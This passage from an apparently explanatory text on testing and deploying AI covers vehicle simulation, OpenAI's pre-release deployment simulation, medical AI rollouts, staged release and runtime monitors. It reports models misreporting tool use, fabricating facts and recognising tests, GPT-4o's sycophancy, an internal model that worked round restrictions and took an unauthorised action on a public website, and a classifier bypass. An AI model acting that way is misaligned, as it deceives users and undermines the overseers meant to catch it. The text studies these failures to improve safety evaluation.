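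Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and that the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. If the car has no other collisions, the true collision rate is one per million trips. The engineers make the pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips. They then weight each collision by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
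|---|---|---|
| Simulated trips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trips on which a pedestrian steps out | about 1 | about 5,000 |
| Collisions to expect | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Likely estimate of the collision rate | 0 | about 1 per million |

The estimate in the last column is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 collisions, 5,000 times the 10,000 trips used here.

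The method depends on the engineers knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000 because low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers haven't thought of this. The true rate is now about 11 per million. But only 5,000 of their simulated trips are ordinary, so about 19 times out of 20 they will see no such crash and still report one per million. Otherwise, a single crash with a weight of about 2 will push the estimate to around 200 per million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a carmaker that runs the simulation once will probably get a figure about one-eleventh of the true rate.

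*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one precaution, building the new probabilities around the most likely version of every kind of dangerous event. This helps when the engineers or their software can find all the kinds.

Developers can also automate the choice of dangerous events. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used AI to train the other cars in a simulation to create encounters that test the automated car's safety. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the training left out the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The team then put a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The evaluation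 ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. If the lower figure held for fatal crashes, the 275 million miles would shrink to 275,000.

Feng and colleagues report that the speed-up keeps the estimates unbiased, meaning they are right on average for the driving data used. But those data may not represent the roads where the car will drive. The real-world data behind Mcity's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from CCAT, the transport research centre that helped fund the work. A carmaker planning to sell in Naples would need local data, such as how often drivers there run red lights.

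### Checking a driving simulator against the road

The basic check on a simulator is to carry out the same manoeuvre in it and on a test track. Suppose a real car brakes for a pedestrian dummy and stops, on average, 1.8 metres short of it, while the simulated car stops 2.1 metres short. That 0.3-metre error doesn't matter much if the simulated car usually stops two metres away, but if the simulated car stops only 0.2 metres away in another scenario, the real car may well hit somebody.

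The EU's approval rules therefore set no simple pass mark for how closely a simulation must match reality. Under the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must justify the tolerance it accepts between the two for each purpose. It must also document the real data used for the comparison, list the scenarios it checked, state the simulator's known limitations and keep every version of the simulator whose results it submits. If the simulator includes randomness, the manufacturer must be able to rerun a trip exactly. The simulator's users also need suitable training, because someone who doesn't know its limits can easily misread the results.

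Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness physical tests, including one with a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and one with a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h. The car also can't brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid, so a manufacturer can't pass the tests by making the car stop for everything.

These rules expect the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator works equally well in scenarios outside that set. This is hard to achieve because engineers rely on simulation most for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, where they have the fewest real measurements. For example, a simulator that predicts braking on dry asphalt to within a few centimetres may still be wrong about what happens when a child runs across black ice.

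Regulators have nevertheless kept and extended this approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way for unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, previously capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, and left the simulator provisions unchanged. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, which require validated virtual test environments, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

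It is less clear how strict this will be in practice. When the forum adopted the rules, UN experts were still revising their advice on what evidence to accept. In its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), UNECE expected a further version in September. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

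Driver-assistance systems, like the one in the earlier example, come under a separate UN regulation. Its text on EUR-Lex also has an annex on the credibility of simulations, alongside one on physical tests. Some engineers hope to drop the physical tests eventually. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares simulated and real tests of driver assistance as a step towards fully virtual approval, because physical tests are accurate but slow, expensive and impossible to repeat in every situation. Dropping them would save time and money, but manufacturers would then have no new measurements to check whether a simulator still matched the cars.

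### Replaying real conversations

A carmaker can use physics to model a braking car. Nobody has equations for what people will type into a chatbot, so OpenAI takes its situations from old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
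2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that another AI model will use to grade the replies. The share of replies that the grader marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and report how far off the forecast was.

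The fifth step is especially valuable, because a developer that has to publish its errors can't easily exaggerate how well its tests work.

The researchers tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The main results therefore provide little evidence about systems like the invoice agent.

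The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence. Most of the others concern deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. In "calculator hacking", for instance, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their automated search would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search after they knew about it.

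### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across three releases and 20 categories. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

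The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but it also tripled.

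Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. It beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The score weights common misbehaviours heavily, so the loss on fabricated facts cancelled the large gain on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation came closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where they changed less. However, selecting categories with large changes puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, and a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

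OpenAI's existing tests offer a fairer comparison. They use "challenging prompts", which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. For large changes in harmful content, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures in either model and so predicted no change. This is a weakness of such tests, though the comparison rests on only 13 cases. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

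The results above use forecasts that OpenAI registered on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before release, and then improved the simulation. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release. They beat the challenging prompts in 7 of 9 categories, but their overall advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

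This evidence suggests that the simulation is more useful for detecting changes in a model's behavior than for measuring them precisely. Assuming unchanged rates may be just as accurate on average, but a developer who relied on that assumption would miss that a new model lies about its tools three times as often as its predecessor.

### Where the errors came from

The forecasts could have been wrong because users had changed since the old conversations, or because the simulated environment (the software and tools around the model) differed from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the users' messages the same as in real use, so any remaining gap between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies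 in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of using older messages.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They have since fixed this, and forecasts for later models should show whether that was the cause.

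Older messages had a smaller effect. Rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

The environment is a much bigger problem for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased agent that can edit real files or send real messages could do the damage the researchers are trying to predict. So they had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

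A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. When the simulation had all these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without the aids. The judge may have missed differences that a stronger model would notice. More convincingly, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

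Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Estimates from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. An auditor could use public conversations for a rough check on a developer's claims, at least for chatbots.

### Models that recognise a test

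A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This is a problem because developers use the test results to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests. The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Their format often made them recognizable, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

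A model may recognise a test when asked without considering the possibility unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how people were overseeing or grading it. Such passages appeared in 62% of the scenarios about deception, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. However, GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested about as often when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations (2.7 of every 100,000 replies) as it did in real use (2.2 of every 100,000). These figures would not include any replies in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

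### What simulation can't show

The people who build a simulator often share the assumptions of those who build the system. Uber's engineers left jaywalkers out of their car's software. If they had also left them out of a simulator, the car could have driven a billion simulated miles without revealing the problem. Testing a model on real conversations reduces this risk, because users supply situations that no engineer would invent. But if a new model can use a tool that the old one lacked, conversations with the old model contain no requests that depend on that tool.

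A plain random sample also can't reliably detect very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if a developer replays 200,000 conversations and finds no failures, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is about one in 67,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million messages a day could still have about 1,500 failures daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

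Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare harms that resemble known ones, but the developer would still have to guess where to look for other rare harms. Williams and colleagues, like OpenAI, recommend keeping the conventional tests for rare, severe harms, even though models easily recognise those tests.

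People also change their behaviour in response to the system. OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out users being misled, getting angry or asking follow-up questions. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but people also adapt over weeks and months. Someone who used an old model to draft emails may trust a better one with their tax return, and stop checking its work after the first few correct answers. Drivers may also grow complacent as they get used to lane-keeping. The carmaker can program its simulated drivers to look away, but it needs trials with real drivers to learn how often they do.

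## Testing in the setting of use and releasing in steps

Trials with real drivers are a form of in-domain testing, which means testing a system with the users, data and conditions it will have in use. Because people can get hurt in these tests, careful developers start where the system's mistakes can't hurt anyone, and let more people depend on it only as they gather evidence that it is safe.

### Why laboratory success may not last

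A system can become much less useful in a new setting because the data are different, even if it recognises each case as well as before. Suppose an alarm for a dangerous infection catches 60% of infected patients and goes off wrongly for 10% of the others. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the infection, the alarm goes off for 60 of them and for 90 others, so 40% of alarms are right. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 have it, the same alarm goes off for 12 of them and for 98 others, so 11% are right and nurses will soon learn to ignore it.

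Test users also differ from real ones. A volunteer in a laboratory has read the instructions and has nothing else to do, while a nurse may be eleven hours into a shift. The system's output also has to arrive at the right point in people's work, because even a correct warning may not help if it reaches the doctor an hour after she has started the treatment.

Testers can easily overlook the incentives that affect how people use a system. If a hospital asks doctors to explain in writing whenever they reject a draft from its ordering assistant, but not when they accept one, doctors will accept more drafts, including wrong ones. Tests of the assistant's accuracy won't reveal this. *TRIAGE*, a paper on how to report and assess medical AI, lists time pressure, incomplete information and interruptions among the reasons offline tests can substantially overestimate reliability in practice.

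### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, so hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

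*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

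Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all stays. By these figures, only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

Epic had reported much better results. One of the Michigan researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic had relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can do well on old records partly by reflecting that suspicion, which doesn't help the doctor.

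Performance also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

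In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found that it beat the first version at all four. The table shows how it performed when the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

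| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The threshold column is the most useful one for anyone planning a release. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and it would have to check its own patients to find out how many fewer. Workflow also mattered, because the new version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. This left out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, though a hospital with a faster laboratory would lose fewer.

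The alerts were live during this study, which makes the results harder to interpret. A doctor who sees an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics. Both are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, making the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

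### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it is not caught in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for review, and results could take ten weeks. Google had a model that could in principle return results within ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

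Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at eleven Thai clinics. Google's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, sensibly, made it reject poor ones. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The clinics told these patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses believed the rejected scans showed no disease, and lost time retaking or editing them.

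The system also had to upload each image, which took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. None of this counts as an error in an accuracy test, which contains only the images the researchers chose.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the procedure during the study so that specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took time from specialists, who were already scarce.

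*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial of supervised use in Thailand's national screening programme, covering 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its answer on the spot, and a retina specialist then checked every image as a safety measure. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. Even with this accuracy, the model could be awkward to use in a dim room with a slow connection. Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

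### The ladder of exposure

Each of these problems could have been found before many patients depended on the software. The usual way to do this is to test and release the system in five steps. First, developers run the system on recorded local data, such as data from the hospital's own patients last year. Second, in silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes new cases as they arrive, but nobody who treats the patients sees the output. Third, in supervised use, staff see the output and a qualified person checks each result. Fourth, in a limited release, a small, monitored group uses the system in ordinary work, and the system can still be withdrawn. Fifth, full release makes the system available to everyone.

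The table applies the ladder to the hospital's ordering assistant.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded local data | Errors on the hospital's own kinds of patients | Late or missing data, new equipment | Error rates within limits fixed beforehand, for each large group of patients |
| Silent running | Broken data feeds, changed patients, badly set thresholds | How staff react to the output | The same limits hold on new patients, also after any correction |
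| Supervised use | Confusing displays, delays, misplaced trust | Errors that appear once checking becomes lighter | Reviewers reliably catch serious errors, and have the time to do so |
| Limited release | Shortcuts and habits that form over weeks | Rare or slow harms, problems at other sites | Enough uses without an unexplained serious event, and a withdrawal that staff have practised |
| Full release | Rare harms, differences between sites | Harms that nobody records | None, but monitoring goes on |

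The last column is a reasonable reading of current practice, not an official standard. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that described silent evaluations, but no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what doctors established about the same patients, and there was less discussion of how staff would work with the tool. Some papers propose firmer conditions for particular steps. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires developers to document how the system copes with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before moving on from silent running.

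For AI that helps choose treatments, the steps should also include a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which concerns AI that helps choose heart drugs, places the trial between the first studies with clinicians and routine use. Only a comparison with patients who receive the usual treatment can show whether using the AI improves patients' health.

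A system that succeeds in one place isn't automatically ready for the next stage of release elsewhere. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a researcher warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. A second hospital can skip some of the development work, but it still needs to try the tool on its own patients.

### What silent running finds

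A team at a children's hospital in Toronto built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, then ran it for five months alongside normal care. A separate research team recorded the predictions so that the doctors never saw them. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model classed all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

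The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model and tried it silently on another 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. Because the first version also ran silently, doctors weren't relying on it when it failed. If they had been, it could have pushed them towards surgery for children who didn't need it.

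A more recent trial is closer to the scale of a national service. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in England, where two people normally read each one. On 115,973 old cases, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. Its rate of false alarms was slightly higher but within the limit set beforehand. The researchers then ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at twelve London sites from November 2023 to February 2024.

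The researchers had set the AI's thresholds using images from around 2016. In the new cases, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds to bring the AI's recall rate to within two percentage points of the human rate. The first service just met this target, with 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the human readers, but at the second the AI's rate was still 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers.

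The AI ranked the images from least to most suspicious as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both phases for cancers found at screening, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. The researchers suspect this was due to newer X-ray machines, a different mix of cases and human readers recalling fewer women than before. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem, and hundreds of extra women would have received a worrying letter.

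The silent phase also revealed obstacles unrelated to the images. Eight of the nine screening services the team interviewed passed cases along on paper, which an AI can't access, and the national computer system couldn't accept the AI's results automatically. But two months was too short to answer other questions. Only 73 women had cancers found at screening, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper comparison needs 150 to 200 such cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, in each group of women.

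A more basic limit of silent running is that it doesn't test how people respond to the output. A companion study tested this by having 22 mammogram readers settle 8,732 disputed or suspicious cases, with either a second human opinion or the AI's. Overall, a human and the AI together did no worse than two humans. However, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that the panels overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a cancer. Most were cancers that humans find hard to see. All 93 would have counted as successes in a silent trial, because nobody would have been there to overrule the AI.

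Randomised evidence is encouraging for AI in breast screening in general. In the Swedish trial MASAI, with 80,033 women in its safety analysis, screening with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44.3%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports these figures and adds that such gains depend on the tool and on how a clinic uses it.

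### The update that users liked

Chatbot makers go through the same steps much faster. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

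OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

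The only warning came from experts who talked with the model before release. They said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their concerns and the good test results, and released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a limited release, but it failed to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training reward with a similar weakness, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. When a test uses the same measure of success as the training, it tends to miss problems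 that the training has exaggerated.

The release reached everyone in about a day, but the problem became clear only two days later, on Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the earlier version on Monday. If OpenAI had limited the release to the first group of users for a week, far fewer people would have used the faulty model.

OpenAI said it would consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes fit the causes well. Holding back a popular model because a few experienced people feel uneasy about it will probably be the hardest promise to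 keep.

### A model that worked for days

A year later the same company had a failure at an earlier stage of release. It had trained an internal model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something that no user would have approved.

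The existing evaluations had missed this because they suited models that work for shorter periods. A model that keeps trying for an hour has many more chances to go wrong than one that stops after two minutes.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that the model tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

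This is a good example of a limited release working as intended, but the evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the problem. OpenAI gives no figures for the replays, and it notes that a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour when given the same task again. Tests built from known failures also favour safeguards designed in response to those failures, much as a simulation of the Tempe crash was an easy test for Uber's new software.

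The limits on access were also imperfect. One of the model's unauthorised actions affected a public website, and although staff reversed it quickly, outsiders had already made use of what they found there. This did no obvious harm, but a system with only a small group of users can still affect people outside that group if it can act beyond it.

### Is release in steps a safety method?

OpenAI concludes that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations. In its view, they also need limited, monitored use, and should use what they learn from it to improve the tests before giving more people access. The GPT-4o case supports this, as do the Thai clinics, where the researchers learned about dim rooms and slow connections by being there.

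Waiting can also harm patients. A Thai patient who waits ten weeks for a result may lose their sight in the meantime, so an imperfect tool used under supervision can be safer than no tool.

One objection to releasing AI in steps is that it uses people as test subjects. Patients and ordinary users often don't know that they are part of an experiment. Women could opt out of the silent mammography trial, and 43 did, although the AI had no influence on their care. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Learning from failures also requires failures to happen, which is unacceptable if the first one is a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges that the failures its evaluations miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

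Some arithmetic shows where each side is right. Suppose a company sells the ordering assistant to hospitals, and one order in 10,000 harms a patient. Staff recognise the assistant as the cause in one harmful case out of ten and report it, and the company needs two days to withdraw the product. On average, ten patients come to harm before the first report, and more during the two days. If *r* is the share of harms that staff report, *p* the chance of harm per order, *n* the number of orders a day and *t* the days needed to withdraw, the expected number of patients harmed is

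1/*r* + *p* × *n* × *t*.

A full release to 4,000 hospitals, with a million orders a day, harms 10 + 200 = 210 patients. A limited release to four hospitals, with a thousand orders a day, harms 10 + 0.2, or about 10. Releasing in steps prevents about 200 injuries, but it does not prevent the first ten. If those injuries are rashes, the company may reasonably accept the risk. If they are deaths, it should have looked for the fault in silent running, which harms no patients.

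The limited release also has to last long enough. Four hospitals will see one harmful order every ten days, so the first report takes 100 days on average. If the company plans to expand after a month without a report, there is a 74% chance that it will hear nothing in that month and go on to harm about 210 patients. Having a pharmacist check every order during the limited release works better here than a slow schedule without checks. If the checks reveal every harmful order, *r* rises to 1, the expected harm falls to about one patient, and the chance of a month without a report drops to 5%.

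Stepwise release works best when harms are small, show up quickly and can be reversed, and when the people exposed know about the release. A clumsy lane-keeping function that annoys test drivers meets these conditions. So does an invoice agent that can lose at most €50 per payment, as long as the bank can recover the money.

Releasing in steps works badly when the harm is severe, delayed or hard to trace. A chatbot that slowly makes lonely people more dependent on it could pass a two-week trial with excellent ratings. A model that behaves well only while it is closely watched would also pass, and would then be given more freedom. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't limit the release at all, because anyone can copy them on the first day. In these cases, most of the evidence has to come before release. If recorded data, silent running and simulation can't provide enough of it,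 the developer should narrow what the system may do before anyone starts to depend on it.

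## Monitoring a system while it runs

Once a system is in full use, nobody can check all its outputs by hand, so developers add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system stops behaving as intended. Monitors are classed as guards in the order of precedence.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a signal, a rule or classifier, a threshold, a response, and a person or mechanism that acts. For the invoice agent, the signal might be each payment's amount and receiving account. A rule can compare these with earlier payments to the same supplier, or a classifier (a model trained to sort cases into groups) can score how suspicious the payment looks. The threshold is the score at which the monitor reacts. A low threshold catches more harmful payments but also holds up more harmless ones. The response may be a line in a log, a message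 to an accountant or a hold on the payment. An accountant then has to phone the supplier, or software has to block the account.

Even a good classifier can't prevent harm if the system fails to stop the output it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that seemed to have completely beaten the safeguards of an Anthropic prototype. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

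Monitors also differ in what they watch. The table gives examples for the invoice agent.

| What the monitor watches | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An invoice in a language the company never tested | Mistakes with ordinary invoices |
| Outputs | A letter that contains another customer's bank details | Harm done through tools, without any text |
| Actions | A payment to an account missing from the supplier register | Payments that are harmful only in combination |
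| Sequences of actions | Forty payments to one new supplier within an hour | Slow changes across thousands of tasks |
| Drift in performance | Suppliers dispute 3 payments in 1,000, up from 1 in spring | A single serious error |

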